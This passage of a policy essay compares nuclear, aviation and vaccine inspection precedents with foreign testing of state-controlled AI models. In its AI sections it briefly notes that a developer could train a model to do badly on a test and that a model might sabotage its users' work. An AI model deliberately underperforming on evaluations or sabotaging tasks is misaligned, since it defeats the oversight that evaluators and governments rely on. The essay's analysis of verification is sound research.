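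The US government was willing to provide finished weapons before it would explain how to make them. Britain had only 14 atomic bombs in 1956. Under Project E, which began in 1957, the United States supplied bombs for British bombers, but American personnel kept custody of the bombs. The Royal Air Force could prepare to use them without learning how they worked, which was a form of black-box access.

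Britain's hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific began in May 1957. The first attempts fell short, but a test in November succeeded, and another in April 1958 got most of its explosive power from nuclear fusion. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Alarm over Soviet science made Americans more interested in pooling knowledge with allies, and President Dwight Eisenhower agreed that month to ask Congress to change the law.

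Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1958 to let American officials share weapon design information, but only with allies that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Britain was the only ally that qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July, and it took effect a month later.

The agreement, which is still in force, covers nuclear materials and technology as well as information. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, called it "the Great Prize". It also revived the kind of close contact that the 1946 Act had ended. Between 1962 and 1991 Britain exploded 24 of its own devices underground in Nevada with help from American staff, and the United States received data from the tests in return.

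### What won access and what made it last

American officials gave Britain access when they expected it to contribute something they needed. Britain's past help did little to protect that access. Britain lost it in 1942 despite its early lead in the science, and again in 1946, a year after helping to finish the bomb.

Independent ability gave Britain results worth trading, and it left the United States with less reason to hide methods that British scientists had already worked out. But Britain had to get quite close to the American level, since having a working atomic bomb in 1952 was not enough to gain access. It is hard to say how much the British hydrogen bomb mattered by itself, because Sputnik had also alarmed the United States, and that alarm might have produced a more limited agreement without the British bomb. Still, Congress required by law that a country make progress on its own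 weapons before the United States could share designs with it, which is unusually direct evidence that ability counted.

The other lesson is that a president's personal promise of access may not hold. The Hyde Park paper depended on Roosevelt, and after his death his successor's officials could not find it. Truman then interpreted his own promise narrowly, and the McMahon Act forbade officials to share even if they wanted to. The 1958 agreement has lasted through many changes of president, probably in part because Congress changed the law first.

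British access to American AI models has no such protection. The Straits Times reported that in October 2026 the White House withdrew its request to hold models back from British testers. A later administration could reverse that decision without asking Congress.

### The bomb as an analogy for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects the US government to take charge of the most advanced AI, used the Quebec Agreement as a model in 2024. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he proposes a close alliance of democracies that would pool their resources to build AI much smarter than people. He would include Britain because of Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of their place in the chip supply chain. The Americans likewise admitted foreigners to the atomic bomb programme for what they could contribute.

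Aschenbrenner presents the agreement as a pact to share resources and restrict the weapon's use. He does not discuss how Groves limited what the British could see, or how the exchange collapsed a year after the war. He points out that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AI project. Confirmation would give Congress some oversight, but it would not ensure that senators knew what the president had promised to allies.

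In *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, Sofi (2026) contrasts the presence of allied scientists at Los Alamos with the exclusion of today's allies from American AI. (AUKUS is a defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States.) Sofi writes that the Manhattan Project admitted allied scientists because winning required pooled scientific capacity. That was true in 1943, but the US government had shut Britain out in 1942, when its advisers thought the United States could manage alone.

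The comparison is limited because the British at Los Alamos helped build the bomb, while a foreign evaluator examines a model that someone else built. An evaluator usually has less to offer, but it can still be useful by designing tests that the other country lacks, as the UK institute did in 2024. This costs far less than building a rival model.

An evaluator seeking black-box access also asks for less than Britain did. Attlee wanted information so that Britain could make its own plutonium, and American officials had to consider what would happen if Britain succeeded. A black-box test would give a foreign government little help in building its own model, so governments may be less reluctant to permit one than the British case suggests. The case is a better guide to requests for model weights or training details.

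The Manhattan Project also did not sell its bombs to the public, so it had no foreign customers to reassure and no ordinary users in Britain. The comparison therefore fits a nationalized AI developer best if the developer keeps its models for the army and intelligence agencies.

A stolen AI model would be much easier to use than a stolen bomb design. Even with scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, Britain took more than five years from deciding to build a bomb to testing one, because it had to build reactors and make plutonium. A country that stole a model's weights would need only enough suitable computers to run it. If foreign testers could copy the weights, a government would therefore have even more reason to fear a spy like Fuchs among them.

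## American and Soviet measurement of each other's nuclear tests in 1988

In August 1988 the US government let Soviet scientists bring instruments to the Nevada Test Site and measure a nuclear explosion. Four weeks later American scientists measured one at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Britain had entered the American bomb programme as an ally with skills to contribute, but in 1988 each government admitted its main enemy to a secret weapons site that it owned and ran. They did this because they could not agree on how to measure the size of each other's tests.

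### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they were observing it in the meantime.

They had planned to check each other mainly with seismic stations outside the testing country. Analysts average the strength of the shaking at many stations to get a magnitude, M, and then work out the explosion's power, or yield, from a formula:

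M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants derived from past explosions of known yield. The Americans had derived their constants largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk absorbs less, so an explosion there produces a stronger signal than one of the same yield in Nevada. The bias correction is supposed to allow for this difference. The need for it had been clear since 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

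In 1977 a US Air Force review panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993) explains that this made legal Soviet explosions near the 150-kiloton limit look like violations. From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" cheating. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above the limit, but no more than expected from random error.

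American officials also described the random error misleadingly. They gave seismic estimates an uncertainty of a factor of two, which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more, so a government planning to cheat could not rely on the error to hide the violation.

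Analysts could also have reduced the error by combining different types of seismic wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z).

If two independent methods of estimating yield are each uncertain by a factor of two, combining them reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Explosions of known yield at the Soviet site would also have let analysts correct for the effect of the local rock.

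The Reagan administration wanted to use a cable system called CORRTEX instead. An electrical cable runs down a second hole, about ten metres from the one holding the bomb. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and a recorder measures how fast it shortens. Scientists calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The administration expected the result to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but the method depends on careful placement. For a test near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

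The Soviet government objected to having foreign instruments so close to a weapon. Troy Wade, a senior official in the US Energy Department's weapons programme, later acknowledged that the instruments could record more than the yield and begin to reveal a bomb's design. In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007), he recalled that the Americans were just as worried about what Soviet instruments might record in Nevada.

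Some of the American enthusiasm for the cable was probably tactical. CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, because the hole has to be prepared in advance, so it could not help police a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of such a ban promoted the cable to keep negotiators busy. Both favoured stricter limits on testing, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group promoting seismic monitoring. But they quote a former Pentagon official, writing in 1988, who said some people in government regarded the cable's limitations as "virtues". Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the same year that the cable would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods.

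### Preparing the sites

The environmental group reached the Soviet test site first. In 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three temporary seismic stations around Semipalatinsk. American and Soviet government scientists met in Geneva that July, and formal negotiations followed in late 1987. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, later described the cable experiments in an interview held by the Nuclear Museum as a way to settle the question "semi-intrusively".

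Negotiators had already worked out some of the precautions for a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, signed in 1976. According to Wade, the visiting side would send two complete sets of instruments, and the host could take both apart to inspect them before choosing which set the visitors would use. Neither country had used this procedure, but it was a sensible answer to the fear that the instruments might also be spying equipment.

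The foreign ministers signed the 105-page agreement for the Joint Verification Experiment at the Moscow summit at the end of May 1988. By then Soviet technicians had been working in Nevada for weeks, and by August there were 45 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The United States carried out six other nuclear tests during their stay and restricted the Soviet team to Mercury, the settlement where they slept, during those tests.

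On 28 June each government gave the other data on five of its past explosions, including their yields, along with rock samples from its test area. The exchange was more useful for seismic monitoring than for the cable method, because it gave each side known explosions to compare with its own recordings. Wade told the newspaper that the Americans had never seen Soviet yields before.

The Americans needed a straight hole at Semipalatinsk for their cable. Soviet engineers warned that they could not drill one, and their attempt failed. When the Americans proposed to do the drilling themselves, Wade thought the experiment was over, but the Soviet side agreed. American military transport aircraft then carried a drill rig, pipes and crew deep into the Soviet Union, with Soviet navigators on board. Wade put the cost of the hole at around $12 million.

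The hosts kept a good deal hidden. In Nevada, fences surrounded the cables connecting Soviet equipment to the American bomb, and signs warned that guards could use deadly force. Americans could not enter the Soviet visitors' trailer camp without an invitation. Each side could search the other's luggage. On 17 July, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, and soil and rock samples in the belongings of three Americans leaving Semipalatinsk. The State Department called it a misunderstanding and did not send the three back. The experiment went ahead, presumably because both governments wanted it to and because hosts who search luggage have already allowed for some visitors taking more than they should.

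### What the measurements showed

The American explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place on 17 August 1988, 2,020 feet (616 metres) below the desert. Its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring methods. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, both countries had teams on the ground with their own equipment, as they would at Semipalatinsk. Each country was also to estimate the yield from distant seismic stations.

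CORRTEX, the American measurement system, gave a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons for the American test, according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine. Taken at face value, this meant the United States had broken the treaty, which limited tests to 150 kilotons. The Soviet news agency reported this and added that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit.

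American officials replied that the test was clearly below the limit, and they may well have been right. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, an explosion of 125 kilotons could produce a reading of 163. But the United States had been slow to make the same allowance for error for Soviet tests.

The Soviet explosion followed on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined measurements of two types of seismic wave to estimate its yield at 113 kilotons, well within the limit. They used calibration curves that predated the test.

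In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Van der Vink and Paine compared four of them with signals recorded in Norway, and all four agreed to within the accuracy claimed for the cable. This further supported the seismic method, though four is a small sample. The US government had six more Soviet yields, from the joint experiment and the data exchange, but refused to release them even though Soviet officials had reportedly agreed to publication. Foreign inspectors may therefore learn things that one or both governments keep from everyone else.

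In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol to the 1974 treaty. Each country gained the right to use the cable method and seismic stations inside the other's territory for tests planned above 50 kilotons, and to send inspectors for those above 35 kilotons. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making ratification possible. That seems fair, although improving relations under Mikhail Gorbachev had made both the experiment and ratification easier. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test a month after the Senate vote, so American inspectors had little chance to use their new rights.

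### Checking a warhead without seeing it

A test's yield is a single number that a government can reveal without explaining how the bomb works. Inspecting a warhead is harder, because most useful measurements reveal something about its design. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* concludes that inspectors will have to accept some uncertainty, because only opening the weapon could remove all doubt.

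An information barrier is a device or procedure that gives an inspector an agreed answer while hiding the secret data behind it. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, developed such barriers between 1996 and 2002 in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries wanted a way to show that they had permanently removed plutonium and uranium from their weapons programmes, including material still in secret shapes or compositions. They could not let the IAEA learn those secrets, because the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons forbids nuclear states to help others build them.

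The project's negotiators considered four levels of checking. The easiest covered only unclassified material, and the most demanding would have followed warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The negotiators chose the second level, under which the IAEA would accept secret objects without trying to establish that they were warheads or parts of warheads. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that anything more would have raised much greater security concerns.

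A check on a sealed container of plutonium would have worked as follows:

1. Detectors measure the gamma rays and neutrons coming from the object. The full readings are secret and stay inside the closed system.
2. The system uses the gamma rays to establish that plutonium is present and whether it is weapons-grade, which the parties defined as at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.
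3. It combines the gamma-ray and neutron readings to calculate the mass, and compares this with an agreed minimum.
4. The inspector sees only whether the object passed or failed.

The host worries that the equipment might leak the readings, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show "pass" whatever it measures. The technicians also had to calibrate it with unclassified material that might be very different from what it would measure later.

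The negotiators used seals and repeated checks to track the material after the first measurement. As a working standard, they designed the sampling to detect a country taking back about 1% of the monitored stock, because they thought a diversion of that size could matter strategically. Inspectors would monitor everything entering and leaving the plants that converted the plutonium to civilian fuel, and would get a controlled look inside once a year to check that no warhead parts were accumulating.

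By November 2001 the United States and Russia were close to agreeing on a model legal text. The project's final report in 2002 found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. Shea, who had an interest in describing the work as a success, concedes that significant practical issues remained, but he attributes the project's failure mainly to politics. A separate plutonium agreement in 2000 had taken away attention and momentum, the new Bush administration did not support the disarmament programme the project belonged to, and Vladimir Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. The two countries declared the project a success and ended it without submitting any material under the new system. Shea and Rockwood write in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still be used.

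Britain and Norway began similar work in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify disarmament. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles, with Norwegians guarding an imaginary weapon and British staff inspecting it. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium, so the exercise put no real secrets at risk. The two countries also built an information barrier that showed a green or red light. Developing it jointly was one way to make a device that both host and inspector could trust. The exercises showed that inspectors from a non-nuclear state could follow such procedures, but gave no evidence that a nuclear state would let them near a real warhead.

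### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the most detailed case for learning from these precedents. Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, countries could check each other's AI development about as well as they have checked nuclear weapons. The record he reviews suggests that inspectors can keep secrets. The IAEA reports no substantiated case of its staff disclosing confidential safeguards information, although they handle a very large amount of it. Governments have also let foreign inspectors into missile bases, while escorting them, checking their equipment, and covering the parts they must not see.

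Baker's argument, however, is mainly about computer chips. He proposes using mechanisms built into advanced chips to check whether a country follows agreed rules when it trains a model. Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects, although *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that they are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. A foreign evaluator wants to know what a finished model can do, which is a different problem.

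One of Baker's examples is closer to the 150-kiloton limit. He imagines a rule that developers must stop training a model once its hacking abilities reach a certain level on an objective benchmark. Governments would first have to agree on the benchmark and the level, and the United States keeps its own threshold for covered frontier models secret. The rule would also address only one danger, since a model that is weak at hacking could still help someone make a biological weapon or sabotage the work its users give it.

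Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, think the main difference between inspecting AI and inspecting nuclear weapons is that AI lacks an objective standard. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Fujimoto and Benz cite a treaty on medium-range missiles, under which inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. They do not think methods for examining the inside of an AI model are mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

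Physical measurements differ from AI tests, but they can also be contentious. In the test-ban dispute, American and Soviet officials argued for over a decade about one number, and shared data did more to resolve the technical question than a better instrument did. AI testers can do something similar, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did when their scores for Llama differed in 2024.

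Calibration cannot establish the upper limit of a model's ability, so a low score is much less reassuring than a low yield. The Kearsarge explosion released the same amount of energy no matter who measured it, but a model's score can rise when somebody gives it better tools, more time or a better prompt. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a test.

Testing a model can also reveal what its owner wants to protect. American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons without obtaining the bomb itself, but British testers who ask a model to find flaws in widely used software may learn what those flaws are. Even a list of the tasks the model completed would show them which defences it can defeat, and a government that planned to use the model against foreign networks would want to keep that secret.

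An information barrier could reduce this problem. The host could run an agreed test on its own computers and tell the foreign evaluator only whether the model had passed a threshold. Like the IAEA at the second level of checking, the evaluator would get only the answer to one narrow question. The two sides would need to fix the questions beforehand, because an evaluator who could keep choosing new ones might learn a great deal. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities. The evaluator would also lose most of what makes testing useful to the UK institute, which reads the model's reasoning and changes its methods during testing.

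The foreign government would also need proof that the host had tested the right model. Cryptographers can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that existing methods do not hide the model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive. A state that considered its model a military secret would probably object even more strongly to revealing the architecture.

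Proving something about one model would not rule out a second, secret one. In Baker's history, the worst weakness of nuclear inspections was that they could miss secret facilities. For years the IAEA's system concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and it failed to notice the secret ones that Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran built. A foreign evaluator of a nationalized developer would be in much the same position, because the state would choose which models to show. The evaluator could learn something about those models but could not tell its own government that nothing more dangerous existed.

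Time is another difficulty. The threshold treaty was ratified 16 years after it was signed, but the bombs it covered changed little in ways that affected their measurement. A frontier model can be out of date within months, so negotiators would do better to agree on a procedure for testing successive models than on the details of a test for one of them. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that the parties can expand, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before the more sensitive long-range ones.

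*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that good verification methods could themselves encourage countries to reach agreements. The 1988 experiment is some evidence for this, since ratification followed two years later. The Trilateral Initiative is evidence against relying on this effect, because six years of work on hiding the secrets did not make either government willing to go ahead. In 1988 both governments already wanted a ratified treaty, and each got to measure an explosion on the other's territory in return for allowing the same on its own.

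## Foreign inspection of Chinese state-owned aircraft and vaccine makers

China has opened two state-owned companies to foreign examiners because it planned from the start to sell their products abroad, whereas the superpowers traded access with each other in 1988. European safety officials are examining the C919 airliner, made by the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC). In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) reviewed a Covid-19 vaccine from the drug company Sinopharm.

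### Why COMAC wants a European certificate

COMAC's C919 is a single-aisle jet that competes with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. It won Chinese safety certification in 2022 and entered service in China the following year, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder (2025). Most countries require their airlines to fly models approved by a major regulator, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration. COMAC most needs EASA's approval, because airlines and leasing companies outside China have consistently said they would want it before considering the C919. COMAC has not sought American approval, which Aviacionaldia's *Comac C919 will need three to six years for European certification* (2025) attributes to tension between China and the United States.

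The C919's customers are mostly outside Europe. Fortune (2024) reported that no European airline had asked EASA to speed up its approval so it could order the jet. Aviacionaldia describes the certificate as a way into Africa and Asia. In *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred*, Chen (2026) reports that an executive at Malaysia Airlines' parent company said Western certification would improve the jet's chances. EASA therefore has more leverage than the European market alone would give it, because other countries trust its judgement.

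### What EASA examines and how it protects secrets

EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes four steps:

1. The manufacturer presents the design, and the safety and environmental rules in force at the time of application become the starting point for the review.
2. The manufacturer proposes how it will prove that the aircraft meets each rule, and EASA decides how closely to involve itself.
3. The manufacturer supplies the proof, through analysis, simulations, and tests on the ground and in the air. These cover the structure, engines, controls, electrical systems and flight performance. EASA's experts look hardest at the riskiest parts, reading documents at their offices in Cologne and watching some of the tests.
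4. If the experts are satisfied, EASA issues the certificate.

The third step takes longest. For a large aircraft, EASA allows five years for the whole project and can extend it.

The Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Civil Aviation Safety* (2018), which the EU and China signed in 2019, requires EASA to rely as far as practicable on tests and inspections by the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) instead of repeating them. But the first time EASA validates a given category of Chinese product, it must apply special scrutiny, particularly to CAAC's methods. EASA must not be more demanding than it would be with a similar European aircraft.

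The agreement requires each side's regulators to help the other's gain "unimpeded access" to the companies they oversee. The 2024 memorandum between the British and American AI institutes gave neither institute anything as strong. In return for access, examiners may request only the data they need to check that an aircraft complies with the rules. They may not disclose trade secrets to anyone else, and receiving a design gives them no rights over it. The regulators can take disputes over data requests to a joint board.

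COMAC needs these protections because EASA also regulates Airbus, COMAC's main European competitor. COMAC has apparently found them good enough. Florian Guillermet, EASA's executive director, said in April 2025 that COMAC was sharing all the information needed for certification, according to Aviacionaldia.

The agreement also settles who goes first, the question that divided the British and American governments in September 2026. EASA can issue its certificate only after CAAC has issued its own, but the two reviews can run at the same time if the manufacturer and both regulators agree. An American rule that home testers go first would be much less of a problem for Britain if it came with a similar written procedure.

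### Visits and test flights in Shanghai

In 2024 an EASA delegation visited Shanghai to check the C919. A source told the South China Morning Post that the visit had raised Chinese officials' hopes of a certificate in 2025 (*China's C919 edges closer to EU landing as regulators give 'positive' feedback*). According to AirInsight, the delegation had tried a flight simulator but had not test-flown the plane.

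Guillermet ended those hopes in April 2025, when he said certification would take another three to six years, which meant between 2028 and 2031. EASA still had to validate the design and components and carry out flight tests. It had been working with COMAC for about four years, although ch-aviation's *C919 certification in Europe not before 2028* (2025) reports him as saying COMAC had not yet formally applied.

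Two EASA pilots flew the C919 from Shanghai's Pudong airport in November 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s C919 airliner put through paces by test pilots* (2026). EASA confirmed the test flights in January (Gibson, 2026, *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval*). It then asked for more flights and set up a near-permanent presence in Shanghai, according to Air Data News' *EASA steps up C919 certification campaign*.

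By July 2026 the test flights were nearly finished. Two unnamed sources cited in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) said the crews had pushed the aircraft "to extremes", with deliberate stalls and spins, and had found no major hardware risks. The sources cautioned that this did not mean certification was imminent.

Little is public about what EASA has asked COMAC to change. One source told the South China Morning Post that the pilots considered the aircraft safe apart from "teething problems that required tweaks", which could mean anything from a warning light to the flight-control software. A foreign airline therefore cannot judge from public sources how serious the faults were. EASA's duty of confidentiality may be one reason for the lack of detail.

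The regulators can also learn from aircraft already in service. China Southern Airlines finished the first heavy maintenance check of its C919 fleet in May 2026, after three weeks and 6,000 hours of labour. In *China’s first C919s get critical ‘C-checks’ as European regulators watch*, Chen (2026) expects the results of such checks to help persuade EASA that the jet will last.

On 20 November 2026, *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) still described EASA's review of the C919 as under way. No foreign airline had yet introduced the aircraft.

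### Pressure on the examiner, and ways round it

China has also tried to hurry the review, according to people familiar with the matter. In early 2026 CAAC withheld final approvals for new Airbus jets to enter service in China. The Standard's *China stalls Airbus approvals to pressure Europe on homegrown Chinese jets* describes this as a signal of impatience with EASA. The delay affected about 20 aircraft, and Airbus's first-quarter deliveries were the lowest since 2009. Airbus called the cause an "administrative topic" and said in April that it had been resolved. EASA said in May that its work was progressing with the full cooperation of COMAC and the Chinese authorities, according to Reuters' *Airbus delivered 81 jets in May after China logjam eases* (2026).

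If the reports are right, China applied pressure that a private manufacturer could not have, since the state that owns COMAC also decides when Airbus can deliver. The pressure had not produced a certificate by late November. It was also somewhat self-defeating, because other countries value EASA's certificate for its independence, and one that China had visibly forced EASA to issue would have been worth less to COMAC's customers.

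COMAC can also sell abroad by winning acceptance one country at a time, as it has done with the C909, an older and smaller jet that airlines fly in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam. Indonesia required evacuation demonstrations and 100 hours of proving flights before its airline TransNusa could operate the jet. On 9 November 2026 CAAC signed a memorandum with Thailand on accepting Chinese-approved aviation products. By that month, according to Wu, C909s and C919s had reached 12 countries outside mainland China, though Chinese airlines operated many of the flights. Each new agreement makes a European refusal less damaging to China and so reduces EASA's leverage. But this approach is slow, and dozens of regulators would recognise an EASA certificate.

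### The review of Sinopharm's vaccine

Sinopharm needed WHO for a similar reason. Many countries lack the staff to assess a new vaccine themselves and rely on WHO's judgement. During the pandemic, a place on WHO's emergency use list helped national regulators approve a vaccine quickly. COVAX, the international scheme that supplied poorer countries, could distribute only vaccines on that list.

The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain had approved Sinopharm's vaccine in December 2020, and dozens of countries were using it by the following spring. A refusal would have deprived Sinopharm of the COVAX orders and embarrassed the governments that had already bought the vaccine, but it would not have closed every foreign market.

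As part of its assessment, WHO inspected the plant on site. It belonged to a Sinopharm subsidiary in Beijing. Inspectors check whether a factory can make every batch to the same standard, and whether its records and quality controls are reliable. This factory grew large quantities of live coronavirus and then killed it with a chemical, so a fault in the chemical step could have been dangerous.

The main evidence that the vaccine worked came from a large trial in the Middle East, because China had too few infections by then to run one at home. Two doses, three weeks apart, prevented 79% of symptomatic cases. Sinopharm gave WHO's reviewers these data before publishing the full trial results, which appeared in a medical journal almost three weeks after WHO's decision.

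WHO's advisers on immunisation were very confident that the vaccine protected adults under 60, but had "very low confidence" in the evidence about serious side effects in older people. The trial had enrolled too few people over 60 to show how well the vaccine worked for them. Women were also underrepresented, and half of the participants had been followed for less than four months.

WHO nevertheless listed the vaccine for all adults on 7 May 2021, reasoning that it probably protected older people too. It asked countries to monitor the vaccine's safety and effectiveness in older people, and required Sinopharm to keep supplying data. The decision was defensible in a pandemic, when many countries had hardly any vaccine, but it left some of the risk with the countries that used the vaccine.

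This soon led to an order from Gavi, the vaccine alliance that handled COVAX's purchases. In July Gavi agreed to buy 60 million doses for delivery by October, with an option to buy more.

WHO also protects commercial secrets by having its outside reviewers sign confidentiality agreements and by leaving commercially sensitive information out of its published reports. These rules did not protect Sinopharm from criticism. The Chinese government accepted that a foreign body might publicly call some of its company's evidence weak, presumably because the listing was worth more than the embarrassment.

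### Whether the same motive would work for AI

In both cases, foreign approval opened a market, and the Chinese government could see that refusing inspection would lose orders. The examiners also had to follow rules about trade secrets, so the companies could let them in without handing their designs to competitors. A nationalized AI developer that wanted to sell abroad would have the same incentive to accept an outside examination if its customers insisted on one.

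AI developers currently do not, for the most part, have to pass foreign government tests to sell their models abroad. A foreign company can subscribe to an American model that no foreign government has tested, whereas a European airline cannot fly a C919 because European regulators have not certified it. Even the EU does not require developers to pass a government test before selling a model there, and passing the UK AI Security Institute's tests does not give a developer access to any market.

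Customers could change this without a new law. Leasing companies want EASA's approval partly because they need to place their aircraft with airlines in many countries. If banks, hospitals or their insurers refused to accept a state-owned model that no trusted foreign institute had tested, its owner would have a commercial reason to invite an institute to test it. The institute would need the trust of buyers in other countries, but not a large home market.

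A state that built models only for its own armed forces or for domestic research would not have this incentive. If it used a research model to design a drug and sold the drug abroad, foreign regulators would examine the drug but would have little reason to ask for the model. Neither Chinese case is evidence about such a developer, because China was trying to export both products and neither was a weapon.

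Even a developer with foreign customers might give foreign evaluators access only to the models it sells abroad. WHO's listing of the vaccine from Sinopharm's Beijing subsidiary did not cover a second vaccine from its Wuhan subsidiary. Foreign approval of an exported AI model would likewise cover only that model.

China also had fewer secrets at stake than the owner of a frontier model would. About 80% of the C919's suppliers are American or European, according to Aviacionaldia, and its engines come from a joint venture between GE Aerospace and the French company Safran. Much of the aircraft's most valuable technology was therefore foreign. Sinopharm made its vaccine by killing a virus, a method many decades old. Both companies also hand their products to customers, who can take an aircraft apart or analyse a vaccine in a laboratory. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet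 keeps the weights, so a foreign evaluator who asked for them would be asking for something no customer gets.

The C919 review process would be too slow for AI, because EASA has worked with COMAC on the aircraft for more than five years, far longer than a frontier model stays current. WHO's emergency listing is a better template because its reviewers accepted incomplete evidence, published the gaps and required more data later.

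## Whether a government would admit foreign testers to its own AI developer

China let foreign examiners inspect its aircraft and vaccine makers because it wanted to sell their products abroad. A government that took over an AI developer for defence might have nothing to sell, so it would need other reasons to admit foreign testers. It would also have more secrets to protect.

### How close state ownership is

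President Trump has said he would not nationalize the leading AI companies. When an interviewer asked whether the government might take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in July. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

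A 5% stake in OpenAI would give officials little formal say over who tests a model. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) said it was unclear what a stake would achieve beyond a closer relationship with the government. The stake would probably need an act of Congress, whereas the government bought its Intel shares under an existing law for the chip industry.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced on 2 June would come much closer to nationalization. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to Fortune (2026). Quartz reports that the government would get board seats and voting power. With half the votes, it could probably block a foreign test or insist on one, although a fund created to pay dividends to citizens might leave such decisions to the companies' managers.

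Other writers expect the state to take control without buying the companies. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that a US government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He thought AI companies might work for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon.

The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this "soft nationalization" and expects it to come in stages. A government first demands to know what developers are building. It then requires permission for some releases and some users, and later moves part of the work into classified facilities. It would seize a company only as a last resort, after a crisis or the failure of milder measures. The essay judges that the United States has already begun this process. China has less need to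 seize its developers because it can steer them through licences, contracts and computing power, and a takeover might drive away their best researchers.

If the essay is right, a government could gain a veto over foreign testers at the second stage, long before it took any ownership. The June export order on Anthropic's models was a temporary veto of this kind.

### Reasons to refuse

Aschenbrenner expects the few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site and work in rooms built for classified material. A foreign official could not enter without a security clearance that the host accepted. A secret model might also have no release date, and so no obvious moment for a pre-deployment test. American testers already face a similar problem. *After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo on American AI policy by Rosen and Covino, notes that the US institute's agreements with developers seem to cover only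 models intended for release, although companies often keep stronger ones for internal use.

A government that classifies a model can still clear selected foreigners to test it, as the United States cleared British scientists for atomic work in 1943. Classification would have a greater effect after the test, because the evaluator could warn its own government but not the public, and outsiders could not judge whether the evaluator had been too lenient. The Cairo Review argues that keeping evaluations classified inside the US government is itself unwise, because the most dangerous models will eventually require an understanding with China.

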